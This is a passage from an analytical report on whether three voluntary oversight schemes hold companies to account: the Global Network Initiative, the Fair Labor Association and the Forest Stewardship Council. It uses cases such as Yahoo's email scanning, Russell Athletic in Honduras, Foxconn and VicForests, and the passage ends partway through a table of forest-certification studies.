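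Three months later, when GNI published the first cycle's results, it conceded that it had not been possible to assess how the companies responded to American national security requests, because the law prevented them from disclosing anything about these. GNI responded by campaigning for legal reform and more openness. That was probably all it could do, since no change to its procedure could release a company from a secrecy order. Its reports on the second and fourth cycles list the same restriction.

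The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left on 1 February 2016 for reasons that GNI had more power to address. The centre's leaders had helped to negotiate GNI's founding. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), they objected to an agreement, announced that week, to admit seven telecom companies as observers and fix the terms of their later membership. They thought GNI should first settle what it could reasonably expect of companies. They also wrote that over the previous year the Board had "retreated" from its commitment to examine whether companies complied with the standard. They thought GNI's annual budget of well under $1 million was far too small, and that GNI was struggling to carry out its most basic functions.

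GNI went ahead and admitted all seven telecom companies in March 2017, and they were assessed in the next cycle. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI 2018/2019 Company Assessments* (2019) announced a new toolkit that put the assessment instructions in one place. In the fifth cycle, GNI added the task force's review before the Board's decision, as Aung explains. These changes meet part of the centre's demand for a better process, but they give the public no more evidence about individual companies.

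The record on compliance is more mixed. Five months after the centre left, the Board declared five companies "compliant" with GNI's principles, which does not look like a retreat. But GNI defined compliance as making good-faith efforts and improving over time. By 2023 it was saying that it preferred this threshold to "a definitive but fleeting rating", and it now asks companies to avoid the word "compliance" when reporting their results. GNI has become more candid about what its finding means, but the centre had wanted a stronger finding.

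Baumann-Pauly, who had written for the NYU centre, was more hopeful. In *Industry-Specific Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives That Govern Corporate Human Rights Standards*, she and her colleagues compared GNI with the Fair Labor Association and argued that schemes which focus on one industry and aim to govern companies' conduct have great potential to develop legitimacy. Their argument concerns how such schemes form, set standards and enforce them, so it could be right about GNI's design even if GNI's assessors miss important events.

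### Yahoo's email scanning

On 4 October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software the previous year to search all its users' incoming emails for information that American intelligence officials wanted. According to Reuters, Yahoo's leaders decided to obey the government's order rather than fight it, and did not involve the company's security team. The team found the software in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had put it there. Yahoo called the report misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems.

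GNI's Board had found Yahoo compliant on 7 July 2016, three months before the Reuters report and more than a year after the security team's discovery. This looks like a miss if the assessment covered the spring of 2015. The first cycle covered 2011 to 2013, according to Hickok, and the third began with events from July 2016, so that spring fell either in the second cycle or in a gap between cycles. The second cycle probably included early 2015, but GNI's announcement of its results does not give the exact period.

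Even if the scanning fell within the period, the law would almost certainly have stopped Yahoo from telling its assessor. EFF had predicted this kind of failure three years earlier. It is hard to blame the Board for missing the scanning, but easier to criticise how GNI presented its finding. GNI listed the limits on disclosing national security requests among the continuing challenges, but it declared Yahoo as a whole compliant when it could have said that the finding excluded an entire class of demands.

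The Reuters account also raises a problem that has little to do with secrecy law, which is that a process review shows only how a company handles the demands that go through the process. If Reuters was right, senior managers at Yahoo bypassed the people who would normally have examined the most sweeping demand. An assessor could still have confirmed that Yahoo had a human rights programme, trained staff and a written procedure for narrowing government demands.

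### Google's Dragonfly project

The Intercept, an American news site, reported on 1 August 2018 that Google had been working on a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, since spring 2017. The app would block websites and searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Many Google employees protested. Google described the work as exploratory, and in July 2019 one of its executives told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

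GNI's third cycle covered the two years from 1 July 2016, according to Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies*. More than a year of work on Dragonfly therefore fell within that period. The press report came a month after the period ended. The fourth cycle's period began in October 2019, so the protests and the cancellation fell in the 15-month gap between the two.

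Journalists revealed Dragonfly before GNI's assessors had finished, so it would be wrong to say the assessors failed to discover it. Vodafone's assessment in the same cycle ran from August 2018 to a Board review in March 2019, and Google's review almost certainly also came after the Intercept's report. Nobody can know whether the assessors would have found the project on their own. Google would have had some grounds for keeping it out of the assessment, since GNI lets companies withhold trade secrets from a report that competitors on the Board will read.

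GNI's Board found that Google was making good-faith efforts during a period when it had secretly worked on a censored Chinese search engine, the same kind of product that had helped prompt GNI's creation. The finding is consistent with GNI's rules, under which the Board weighs the whole record, and Google never launched the app. A company should arguably be free to explore a risky product as long as it examines the risks before release. But the favourable finding did not mean that Google had settled the question of Chinese censorship.

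### What public information can show

By contrast, the research project Ranking Digital Rights scores companies on what they publish about policies that affect expression and privacy, and it needs no access to their files.

Ranking Digital Rights' method would not have caught Yahoo's email scanning either. In 2017, after Reuters had reported the scanning, Microsoft and Yahoo had the highest governance scores of the 22 companies in the project's *Internet and mobile companies*. Facebook came next, level with Vodafone, and the project's profile of Facebook mentioned GNI's finding of compliance. The two sources are therefore not fully independent, because a good result from GNI can become part of the public record on which others judge the company.

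Public information is more useful for finding out what companies keep from their customers. Governments sometimes order telecom companies to cut off the internet, and the campaign group Access Now counted a record 313 such shutdowns in 2025. Solis, writing for Ranking Digital Rights, reports that all 12 telecom companies in its latest study published something about how they respond to these orders, but only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many they had received. Overall, the companies were less open about shutdowns than they had been four years earlier. GNI has no comparable figures because it does not score or rank companies.

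The two sources also describe Orange, the French telecom company, differently. GNI's Board found in both 2018/19 and 2021/22 that Orange was making good-faith efforts "with improvement over time". Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* reports that Orange gained nearly nine points in the latest ranking, the largest rise of any company, after several years of stagnation. Both may be right, since Orange could have improved its internal procedures without publishing more about them, but the public had to take the improvement GNI found largely on trust.

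## Did the Fair Labor Association's factory inspections hold brands to account?

The Fair Labor Association (FLA) publishes outside examiners' findings at individual sites, which the Global Network Initiative keeps confidential. Since June 2003 it has released reports on single factories that list the violations and the brand's plan for correcting them, so other people can compare the findings with what they know from elsewhere. The inspections found thousands of safety and pay violations, and the FLA reports that brands at least partly corrected most of those it rechecked. The inspections did much less for workers trying to form a union.

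### How the scheme works

Members of the Fair Labor Association (FLA) promise to apply a code in their supply chains that covers child and forced labour, wages, hours, safety, discrimination, harassment and the right to form a union. Each brand inspects the factories that make its goods and gives the FLA a list of them. FLA staff choose a sample and send a monitor to each factory in it without warning. According to the FLA's *2006 Annual Public Report* (2006), the brand and its supplier then have 60 days to draw up a corrective action plan. The FLA evaluates the plan, collects evidence that the brand has carried it out and sometimes sends a monitor back. It posts the findings once the plan is final.

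In 2005 monitors for the Fair Labor Association (FLA) visited 99 of the 3,753 factories on members' lists and reported 1,587 violations, an average of 16 per factory. At that rate the FLA would have needed 38 years to visit every factory once, so it also judges the brand's own system. *Fair Labor Association* (Shen 2007) lists the criteria for accrediting a company's compliance programme, which include training the company's own inspectors, correcting violations on time and giving workers a confidential way to report problems. Accreditation mainly reviews the company's processes, while factory inspections check what happens to workers.

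### Who chose the monitor

The FLA's founders disagreed about independence from the start. Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, reports that the unions in the group President Clinton convened wanted a living wage, public factory locations and monitors free of corporate influence. They also wanted to put pressure on governments that restricted unions, and the companies threatened to leave over this last demand. In April 1997 the companies and the more moderate NGOs agreed on a code without these demands, and the unions and several NGOs walked out.

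The original rules gave brands considerable control. Under the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999), a brand picked its monitor from those the FLA had accredited. The brand paid for the inspections, though the FLA would refund up to half the cost in the first few years. The brand proposed which factories the monitor should visit first, and the FLA would normally accept the list if it reflected the risks. The monitor reported to the brand before it reported to the FLA.

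Critics objected that firms could choose and pay their own monitors. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring International Labor Standards* (2004), the FLA's board responded by having FLA staff take over choosing the factories and monitors and signing the contracts. Brands still paid, but through an FLA fund. Shen dates the requirement to publish results to 2002, and the first 50 factory reports went online in June 2003. They gave the brand, country, product and number of workers, but left out the factory's name and location.

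The brands lost control of the inspections, but they also faced fewer of them. The charter had required monitors to visit at least 30% of a brand's factories in its first two or three years, and normally 10% a year after that. The new sample was about 5% of factories, and monitors visited less than 3% in 2005. This was probably a good trade, since a brand can prepare for an inspection it has arranged, but it meant that FLA monitors would never visit most factories.

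One early success depended on tips from outside the inspection system. Student activists reported that BJ&B, a baseball cap factory in the Dominican Republic, was discriminating against union members. Nike, Reebok and Adidas, which bought from the factory, also complained to the FLA. The FLA sent monitors in 2002 and joined the brands and the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a rival investigator, in pressing the managers. The National Research Council reports that the managers signed a collective agreement with the union in March 2003.

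### What 805 inspections found

Mark Anner, a labour scholar at Pennsylvania State University, studied how evenly the inspections covered the code. The FLA would not share its raw data, so Anner went through all 805 factory reports for 2002 to 2010 by hand and counted the violations in each area. He found 14,401, about 18 per factory. Health and safety made up 40% of them, and wages, benefits and hours 31%. Only 5% concerned freedom of association, the right to form a union, bargain collectively and strike.

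A low share does not by itself prove that monitors missed anything, because one factory can have a dozen separate safety faults. Anner therefore compared the FLA's reports with two rankings of countries' labour rights by independent experts. Both rankings placed Guatemala among the worst countries, yet the FLA's reports recorded no violation of freedom of association there in nine years. Across countries, the FLA's results correlated only weakly with the two rankings (0.16 and 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match), while the rankings correlated at 0.63 with each other.

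Anner also looked at the FLA's complaints procedure, through which anyone can report a member's supplier. In the 19 complaints the FLA investigated over the same years, freedom of association accounted for 32% of the violations. In Vietnam, where the law does not allow independent unions, FLA monitors found an average of one breach per factory across the 24 benchmarks on freedom of association. Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, judged that every factory it assessed there violated freedom of association.

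Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. Unions and their allies complain about what matters to them, so a high share there is unsurprising. Better Work counted the restrictions in Vietnamese law against each factory, which FLA monitors mostly did not do. The country rankings cover whole economies, while the FLA visited a small number of factories in each country. The published reports may also omit some of what monitors found, since the National Research Council reports that FLA-accredited monitors had found violations of union rights at a Guatemalan supplier of the brand Liz Claiborne before the summer of 2003. But all the comparisons suggest the same conclusion, and nine years without a recorded violation in Guatemala is hard to explain by sampling.

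Brands were also less likely to correct violations of freedom of association. According to the FLA's figures for 2007 to 2010, they fully or partly corrected 38.5% of them, compared with an average of 72% for all other violations and 85.5% for child labour. The most common remedy was to write a policy, followed by a training course. Anner found no case between 2002 and 2009 in which a factory was penalised for violating freedom of association. Training will not stop a manager who is dismissing union members on purpose, though it may help one who does not know the law.

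The FLA says these violations are complex and take longer to fix. Anner thinks the brands' interests matter more. A brand protects its reputation when it removes child labour or unblocks a fire exit, but a strong union can raise its costs and interrupt its orders. In 2010 membership dues supplied $3.7 million of the FLA's $4.35 million income, and about two thirds of the dues came from companies. These companies could leave for an easier scheme, which gave FLA staff a reason not to push them too hard.

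Complexity could well explain why problems took so long to fix. It explains less well why monitors found so little, since the FLA could have hired specialists in union rights. The inspection reports are not enough to establish the FLA's motives. A dispute in Honduras is better evidence, because the FLA did hire a specialist there and then rejected the specialist's conclusion.

### Russell Athletic in Honduras

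Russell Athletic, a subsidiary of Fruit of the Loom, made clothes with university logos at two factories it owned in the city of Choloma. American universities license their logos to such companies and can withdraw the licence. Many of these universities also belonged to the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), which students, unions and NGOs had set up as an alternative to the FLA. The WRC takes money from universities, foundations and governments but not from brands. It investigates mainly when workers complain, and it names the factories.

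In 2007 the WRC found that Russell had unlawfully dismissed 145 workers at the two factories for trying to organise unions. Russell said it was cutting staff for economic reasons and accused the WRC of bias. Under pressure from universities, it commissioned an investigation through the FLA. The monitoring firm, ALGI, reached the same conclusion as the WRC. By then several universities had suspended or ended Russell's licence. Russell gave back pay to 142 of the workers, rehired the 62 who wanted to return and recognised the unions. Worker Rights Consortium (2008) describes this dispute as background to a second, larger one.

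Russell closed one of the two factories in April 2008 and let its workers transfer to the other, Jerzees de Honduras, which employed about 1,800 people. The union there began negotiating its first contract in July. Russell's last offer would have raised the basic wage by 16 cents a day over three years. Negotiations reached an impasse on 3 October, and five days later Russell announced that it would close the factory, citing business reasons. Less than two months earlier, it had assured the WRC that it had no plans to do so.

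Four investigators examined the decision.

| Investigator | Working for | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRC | Universities | 59 workers interviewed away from the factory, three management employees, bargaining records | Hostility to the union was a significant factor |
| Cahn Group | FLA | Documents at the parent company's headquarters in Kentucky | Demand for fleece had fallen, but the case needed more investigation in Honduras |
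| ALGI | FLA | Written records, and interviews with workers, many of them inside the factory | No evidence of hostility "beyond a shadow of doubt" |
| Adrian Goldin, an ILO consultant | FLA | A review of the case and of ALGI's methods | The union was, to a significant extent, a reason for the closure |

The FLA brought in Goldin only after labour groups had filed ten challenges to ALGI's report. Goldin found that ALGI had given almost no weight to what workers said. ALGI had interviewed workers in groups, where a colleague might report them, and a manager had stood outside the door for part of the time. Workers interviewed by the WRC chose where to meet and described open threats. *Russell Athletic Tries to Keep the Shirt on Its Back (A)*, a business case study, quotes several of these threats from the WRC's report, including "This factory is going to close because of the union".

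The FLA considered its three reports and accepted that the closure was "principally a business matter". This does not quite contradict the WRC, which had asked whether hostility to the union was a significant factor, since demand for fleece may have fallen and Russell may also have wanted to be rid of the union. But under the FLA's test, a company could break the code by closing a factory partly to get rid of a union, as long as business reasons mattered more. ALGI's standard of proof was stricter still, and it put the burden of proof on the workers. The FLA's own benchmarks, which Anner reprints, require the employer to supply proof of its reasons when workers dispute a closure.

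The WRC's case also had weaknesses. The WRC could not test Russell's business explanation because the company had not offered free access to its records and executives, and the WRC's witnesses stood to lose their jobs. But the threats, the timing and Russell's earlier dismissals under a similar excuse made a strong case, and the FLA's own specialist agreed with it.

Students then campaigned for universities to drop Russell, and about 110 universities cut their contracts or let them lapse. Lynda Yanz, an FLA board member from the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group, also pressed for a different ruling. The FLA eventually ruled that Russell had violated freedom of association and placed the company under review. According to Anner, Russell reopened the factory, recognised the union and bargained in good faith. *Pitt and the Worker Rights Consortium* (Wooley 2013), a student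 campaign's paper, describes the factory as new and adds that the WRC mediated the agreement. In both accounts, workers regained jobs they would have lost under the FLA's first decision.

### Apple and Foxconn

The Foxconn case tested the FLA in a new industry, at far greater scale and with international press coverage. Foxconn assembled iPhones and iPads for Apple in China. News reports in 2010 linked the suicides of 13 workers to harsh discipline and excessive overtime. The next year, an explosion killed three people at a plant making Apple products. Apple joined the FLA in January 2012 and asked it to investigate. Anner reports that Apple paid $250,000 in dues and a further six-figure sum for the investigation.

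The FLA's investigation of Foxconn began badly for the FLA's reputation. Its president, Auret van Heerden, remarked on how clean and tranquil one factory was, and activists feared a whitewash (Elmer-DeWitt, *No whitewash*, 2012). But the investigation was much more thorough than a normal inspection. According to The Next Web, FLA staff spent more than 3,000 hours in three factories, interviewed hundreds of workers and managers, and anonymously surveyed 35,500 randomly selected workers. That was about one in eight of the 288,800 workers on Apple's lines, a Foxconn figure reported in the FLA's *SCOPE Workforce Perception and Satisfaction Report*. The share would be larger if the workforce was close to 180,000, as the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Controversy surrounds Foxconn investigation* (2012) reports.

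The final report, published at the end of March, ran to 197 pages, while most FLA factory reports had fewer than 16. Backer (2012) reproduces its findings, which included at least 50 problems under the FLA's code and Chinese law. DW's *Apple workplace violations* (2012) reported that working hours routinely exceeded the legal limits. Foxconn paid unscheduled overtime in half-hour units, so a worker who stayed 29 minutes late was not paid for that time. In the survey, 43% of workers said they had experienced or seen an accident. Managers and senior staff dominated the factory union, and most workers did not know that it represented them.

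Apple and Foxconn agreed to let workers elect their representatives without interference from managers, to pay for all overtime, and to bring hours within the legal limit by July 2013 without reducing pay. The FLA therefore allowed Foxconn to exceed China's legal limit on overtime for another 15 months. A sudden cut in hours would have been hard on workers who depended on the extra pay, but it is odd for a private American organisation to set a deadline for complying with Chinese law.

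The first follow-up report, in August 2012, was very favourable, finding that the two companies were carrying out a "robust" plan. *Polishing Apple*, a paper published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argued that the FLA had given both companies undue credit. Scott Nova of the WRC helped to write it. Students and Scholars Against Corporate Misbehaviour (SACOM), a Hong Kong labour group, had interviewed more than 170 workers between March and May and concluded that violations "remain the norm", according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body. SACOM's sample was small, some of its interviews took place in Zhengzhou, where the FLA had not inspected, and it finished before Foxconn had had much time to change. Its findings are therefore a reason to treat the August report with caution, but they do not refute it.

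The critics' objection about Apple itself is harder to answer. In *Sweatshops Are Good for Apple and Foxconn But Not for Workers*, SACOM complained that the FLA said nothing about Apple's buying practices, and attributed this to Apple's funding of the FLA. The FLA had named high staff turnover as a root cause of excessive overtime but, as Anner points out, did not mention Apple's short deadlines. In one case Foxconn woke workers at midnight, gave them tea and a biscuit, and put them on a 12-hour shift because Apple wanted new screens fitted at once.

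In a press release reproduced by TechPowerUp, the FLA defended its independence by saying that companies join voluntarily, but once they do, the FLA sets the rules, has full access to suppliers, and owns and publishes the findings. The long list of violations it reported at Foxconn supports its claim of independence from Foxconn. Apple's money may have had more influence on which questions the FLA asked about Apple, though nobody has shown that it did.

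### Why some findings had consequences

Publishing the inspection reports gave outsiders limited help. According to the National Research Council, one labour rights group used the first published factory reports to accuse two FLA members of violating union rights. But these reports did not name the factories, so nobody could interview the workers to check whether the monitor had missed something. The Foxconn report did name the factories, which is why SACOM could challenge it within months.

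A rival investigator made a lenient judgement harder to sustain. Without the WRC's report, the universities would have had little but Russell's account and the FLA's, and the closure would probably have gone ahead as a business decision. The WRC was six times as likely as the FLA to find violations of freedom of association in the factories it investigated, though a higher rate is to be expected because it mostly goes where workers have complained. It is also much smaller than the FLA and carried out only 56 inspections between 2002 and 2010. It remains active, and in June 2026 it secured nearly $6 million in wages for more than 750 garment workers at a Target supplier in Guatemala (Singsit, 2026, *WRC secures $6m back pay for garment workers in Guatemala*).

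The universities could make Russell act on the investigators' findings because they could take away business and depended on Russell for little in return. Foxconn's workers had no equivalent, since the customer with the most influence over the factories was Apple, whose own deadlines were part of the problem. Van Heerden has called it a stroke of genius that the FLA relies on brands' contracts with their suppliers, because a factory fears losing a large customer more than it fears local law. This works when the brand wants the factory to change, but it works much less well when the brand's orders cause the violation, or when the brand owns the factory and wants the union gone.

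### The programme in 2026

The Fair Labor Association (FLA) now pays more attention to the brand's own part in bad conditions. Its *Fair Labor Highlights* (2026) announced new guidance on responsible purchasing in July, covering the kind of pressure that critics had accused the FLA of ignoring at Foxconn. The FLA's board still approves the monitors. *Approved monitoring organizations and assessors for manufacturing* lists seven organisations and three freelancers, each approved for particular countries, and says that the FLA publishes their factory assessments. The board also still accredits companies' compliance programmes, most recently those of Next Level Apparel and Delta Galil in October 2026.

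Another outside body has examined the FLA's rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidance on how clothing companies should find and deal with harm in their supply chains. The FLA volunteered to have its rules compared with this guidance. A German development agency paid for the comparison with a grant, and the work ran from May 2024 to June 2026.

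In its July 2026 response, the Fair Labor Association (FLA) said the OECD had found that the FLA's standards addressed all six steps of the guidance and had comprehensive requirements on purchasing. It acknowledged room for improvement in how companies decide which risks to tackle first, consult the people affected, report to the public and provide remedies. The FLA promised to take the findings into account in the ongoing revision of its principles. Several of the gaps resemble the older criticisms, particularly on remedies and public reporting.

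The OECD has also assessed Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), a rival certification scheme that an American clothing trade association set up, and judged it "not aligned". WRAP (2026) calls this misleading because it certifies factories and has never claimed to cover everything a brand should do. Such public comparisons could weaken a brand's threat to leave for an easier scheme, if the brand's customers pay attention to them.

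The OECD reviewed only the FLA's written standards. Its *Alignment assessment of sustainability initiatives for due diligence* distinguishes such reviews from full assessments, which also examine how a scheme works in practice. The Dutch Fair Wear Foundation has had a full assessment. Nobody has repeated Anner's count for FLA inspections conducted since 2010, although the factory reports are public.

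## How reliable is Forest Stewardship Council certification?

Researchers can measure tree loss from satellite images and count a forest's animals with automatic cameras, so they have been able to test the effects of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification more directly than those of the Global Network Initiative or the Fair Labor Association. The results are mixed. In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, large mammals are much more common in certified logging areas than in uncertified ones nearby, but economists detected no effect on deforestation in Mexico. Academics, campaigners and journalists have also found apparently illegal logging that certifiers had not objected to.

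### Who makes the rules and who checks the forests

FSC's members propose and vote on its rules. According to FSC's *FAQ* (2020), the economic, social and environmental chambers each hold a third of the vote, however many members they have. Within each chamber, the global North and South each hold half the votes. The timber industry therefore cannot outvote the others by recruiting more companies.

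Some environmental groups have been dissatisfied with this balance. Earthsight's *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021) is a letter to FSC's board from 33 NGOs, some of them FSC members. They complained that timber interests were drowning out environmental voices and that certifiers could vote on the standards they were paid to apply.

FSC's principles include obeying the law, respecting indigenous peoples' rights and protecting valuable habitats, and national standards adapt them to local conditions. A forest manager who wants the label hires and pays a certifier. The certifier both examines the forest and decides whether it meets the standard, whereas in the Global Network Initiative the board makes that decision. FSC acknowledges that this payment creates an "inherent conflict of interest", but said in 2020 that nobody had proposed an alternative that would work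 for a global scheme. The NGOs suggested paying certifiers through escrow accounts controlled by a third party.

FSC's main safeguard is Assurance Services International (ASI), which accredits the certifiers and checks their work. FSC set up ASI and still formally owns it, but handed control to a separate supervisory board in 2017. An independent committee at ASI decides whether to accredit, suspend or drop a certifier. FSC's *Certification Body Accreditation* explains that ASI checks each certifier every year, in its offices and in the field. ASI can also inspect a certified company directly and compare its findings with the certifier's report.

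These checks rely on small samples, much like the audits. During one field check in the Australian state of Victoria, ASI assessors visited 15 sites in 11 forests over three days. Outside groups had suggested some of the sites, which makes it harder for a forest manager to show only the best places.

### One forest, from audit to suspension

Suppose a timber company manages 63,000 hectares of natural forest, divided into nine similar units. It chooses a certifier, which must follow FSC's *Specific Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025). Because the forest is larger than 50,000 hectares, the certifier first does a preliminary evaluation to find likely problems. At least 30 days before the main audit, the certifier enters the planned dates and a contact for comments in FSC's database.

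The certifier then visits a sample of the units. The minimum is 0.8 times the square root of the number of similar units, rounded up. For nine units this gives 2.4, so the auditors must visit three. For 100 units they need to visit only eight. The certifier chooses the units, preferably with a random element, and picks sites within them where a breach seems most likely. Its auditors inspect the sites, read records and interview workers. They may send the company their checklist in advance and ask it to note where the evidence is.

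If auditors find that a company has broken a rule, for example by felling trees too close to a stream, FSC calls this a nonconformity and the certifier must grade it as major or minor. It is major if it is likely to defeat the purpose of the rule or undermine a significant part of the company's management system. The company receives a corrective action request and must fix the problem. Under the old rules, it could get its certificate while minor nonconformities were still open, but FSC (2023) explained that this would have to change to match an international standard for certifiers.

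For a forest of this size, two independent peer reviewers read the draft report and comment on whether the fieldwork was adequate and whether the findings justify the proposed decision. The certifier must respond to their comments in writing, but it makes the final decision.

A certificate lasts five years, and auditors return at least once a year. In a 2020 report on Maryland's state forests, SCS Global Services, an American certifier, wrote that its auditors would visit at least two units each time but would not check everything, because the cost of a full annual check would be prohibitive. If a national risk assessment rates a requirement as low risk, auditors need not look for evidence on it after the main audit unless someone has made a substantiated allegation. They can instead record that they saw no evidence of a breach.

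If an annual audit finds a major problem and the company doesn't fix it in time, the certifier suspends the company's certificate, according to a report by NEPCon, another certifier. The certifier also writes a public summary of each evaluation, which can give readers small details about a named forest. For example, the same NEPCon report lists a minor nonconformity under the rules for tapping maple trees.

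### Following the wood

A forest certificate is little evidence that a table with an FSC label contains wood from that forest. The companies that process and trade the wood need their own chain-of-custody certificates and must track how much certified wood they buy and sell.

A trader could buy 100 cubic metres of certified boards from a sawmill, add 100 cubic metres of uncertified ones and sell all 200 as certified. If the trader has forged the purchase invoices, the trader's auditor may find that the accounts add up. To expose the fraud, someone has to compare those invoices with the sawmill's sales records, which a different certifier may audit. Sawing makes such comparisons harder because part of every log becomes waste, so volumes shrink even at honest companies.

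FSC and ASI compare trading partners' claims in supply chains they consider risky, according to FSC's *System integrity*. After investigating Ukrainian charcoal in 2019, FSC suspended 11 certificates and terminated nine. FSC says later checks found almost no errors in that trade, which suggests such investigations work where FSC carries them out. But in 2021 the 33 NGOs pointed out that FSC did not require every product to be traceable to its source. They also wanted FSC to publish summaries of chain-of-custody audits, as it does for forest audits. FSC (2026) consulted on a second draft of new chain-of-custody standards in May and June.

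Some labelled products also contain wood from forests without full FSC certification. FSC allows this if the wood meets its Controlled Wood standard. That standard excludes wood from illegal logging and from logging that threatens the most valuable habitats, but it is less demanding than full certification.

### When certifiers interpret the law

VicForests, Victoria's state-owned logging business, sought approval under the Controlled Wood standard in 2019. State law generally forbids logging on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, partly to keep eroded soil out of the water supply. Two researchers at the Australian National University sent the auditors an analysis of logging on steep slopes. Taylor and Lindenmayer summarise it in *Spatial analysis of logging on steep slopes*.

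In *Stakeholder engagement in a Forest Stewardship Council Controlled Wood assessment*, Taylor and Lindenmayer (2021) used a digital terrain model to examine 214 areas that VicForests had logged in one water catchment between 2004 and 2019. They found slopes steeper than the limit in 160 of them (75%). The certifier, SCS Global Services, maintained that logging was allowed on these slopes, which contradicted the regulator's interpretation of the rules.

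The 75% figure may include legal logging, because the law permits logging on steeper ground for up to 10% of the planned harvest area if the company has managed the risk of soil movement, and different terrain models give different slopes. The Conservation Regulator (2021) received allegations covering the same years and said that modelled data alone could not prove a breach. After its own analysis and site visits, it found two breaches. It warned VicForests but did not prosecute, because it found no environmental harm. Most of the other allegations were more than two years old, which was too old for legal action.

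VicForests did not get its approval either. FSC reports that SCS found it had not met the Controlled Wood criteria. VicForests replied that it had met the vast majority of them and that the auditors' objections concerned outdated harvesting methods. SCS was lenient about the slopes but still failed the company, so the case is weak evidence that certifiers approve bad companies, and better evidence that a certifier may adopt a reading of the law that the regulator rejects.

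Earthsight, a British NGO, raised a similar problem in Ukraine in 2020. Its report *Flatpacked Forests* accused certified foresters of felling trees during the "silence period", from April to mid-June, when animals are breeding. The stated purpose of this "sanitary" felling was to remove damaged or diseased trees. FSC replied that Ukrainian law was unclear. Its certifiers interpreted the law as forbidding sanitary felling only in areas the local authority had designated, and the company Earthsight named had worked outside those areas.

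ASI shared this interpretation, so its checks could not have corrected the certifiers if the interpretation was wrong. FSC asked the Ukrainian authorities what the law meant only after Earthsight had published its report. By its own account, however, FSC had terminated the certificates of 29 organisations in Ukraine and had rejected four state forest enterprises based on satellite monitoring for illegal amber mining. It also conceded that certifiers had no common method for choosing which sites to inspect, and that logistics and lack of time affected the choice.

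FSC's current auditing rules are stricter about unclear laws, requiring certifiers to apply the most rigorous official interpretation when public authorities disagree about what a law means. This could help in a case like Ukraine's, but it does not clearly cover a disagreement between a certifier and a single regulator, as in Victoria.

### How common are the failures?

The largest collection of cases comes from Deforestation Inc., an investigation published in March 2023 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 39 media partners. GIJN's *How a Global Team Used Data to Interrogate Green Claims* describes how 140 journalists gathered court records, inspection reports and import data. The journalists identified 48 auditing firms that had approved forest-product companies facing accusations such as illegal logging or the use of false permits. Since 1998, communities,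 campaigners and government agencies had accused more than 340 certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing.

About 50 of those companies held a certificate when a government agency fined or convicted them. These cases are the strongest evidence because they rest on more than accusations. In Finland, for example, courts fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas. The auditors left the fines out of their reports, and the companies kept their certificates.

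The investigation shows that auditors in many countries have missed or ignored serious violations. It covered several labels, including FSC's main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), so its totals are not for FSC alone. It also doesn't show how often auditors fail, because the journalists did not take a random sample of certified companies and many government databases do not name offenders.

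ASI declined to answer questions about how companies came to be accused of wrongdoing after certification. It said it had blocked 88 companies with FSC certificates over the previous five years. Linda Brown, a co-founder of SCS Global Services, said critics were treating exceptions as the rule.

### What happens to the trees and the animals

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests is misleading, because managers who already run their forests well need to change less to pass the audit and are therefore more likely to seek certification. If their forests lose fewer trees afterwards, that might have happened without certification.

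Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tried to solve this problem in Mexico. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2012 on 3,010 forests, 64 of which had been certified at some point. They matched each certified forest with uncertified ones in the same region that had similar features, such as size and distance from a city. They then examined whether tree loss in a forest changed when it was certified, allowing for changes that affected all the forests in a given year. This removes the effect of lasting differences between forests, including unrecorded ones such as management skill.

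Research on Forest Stewardship Council certification in Mexico found no statistically significant effect on tree loss. The estimates pointed towards slightly more tree loss under certification, though this could easily be chance. The results also don't rule out a modest benefit, since the published margins of error are roughly compatible with certification reducing tree loss by a quarter. The forests were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year on average, and early certification in Mexico had focused on forests that were already well managed, so there was little room for improvement.

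The auditors' demands fit this explanation. *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2014) examined 1,162 corrective action requests that auditors issued to 35 certified Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters. But the paper also discusses a study by Newsom and Hewitt of 129 forests in 21 countries, which found that most requests called for substantial changes on the ground.

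The best evidence in FSC's favour concerns wildlife. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven nearby uncertified ones. They set up cameras at 474 locations on similar terrain. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photos and recorded 55 mammal species.

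Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions as in uncertified ones. The difference was larger for big animals. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often, and mammals weighing between 10 and 30 kilograms 3.5 times as often. Mammals under 10 kilograms showed no difference. This pattern suggests that hunting explains the difference, since hunters prefer large animals, which also recover more slowly. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions, where companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers.

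However, the researchers had no data from before certification, so companies that sought the label may already have controlled hunting better. One certified company also refused to let the researchers in, and fourteen concessions is a small sample. Still, the difference in large mammals is big and consistent, and the measures against hunting are a plausible explanation.

Results across other studies are also mixed. The table includes the six earlier studies Blackman and colleagues could find that tried to account for certified forests starting from a better position.

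| Place | What researchers measured | Result for FSC forests |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Tree loss before, during and after certification | No detectable effect |
| Kalimantan, Indonesia | Tree loss over three periods | Less deforestation, but more small gaps in the forest |
| Peru and Cameroon (two studies) | Tree loss compared with similar forests | No reduction |
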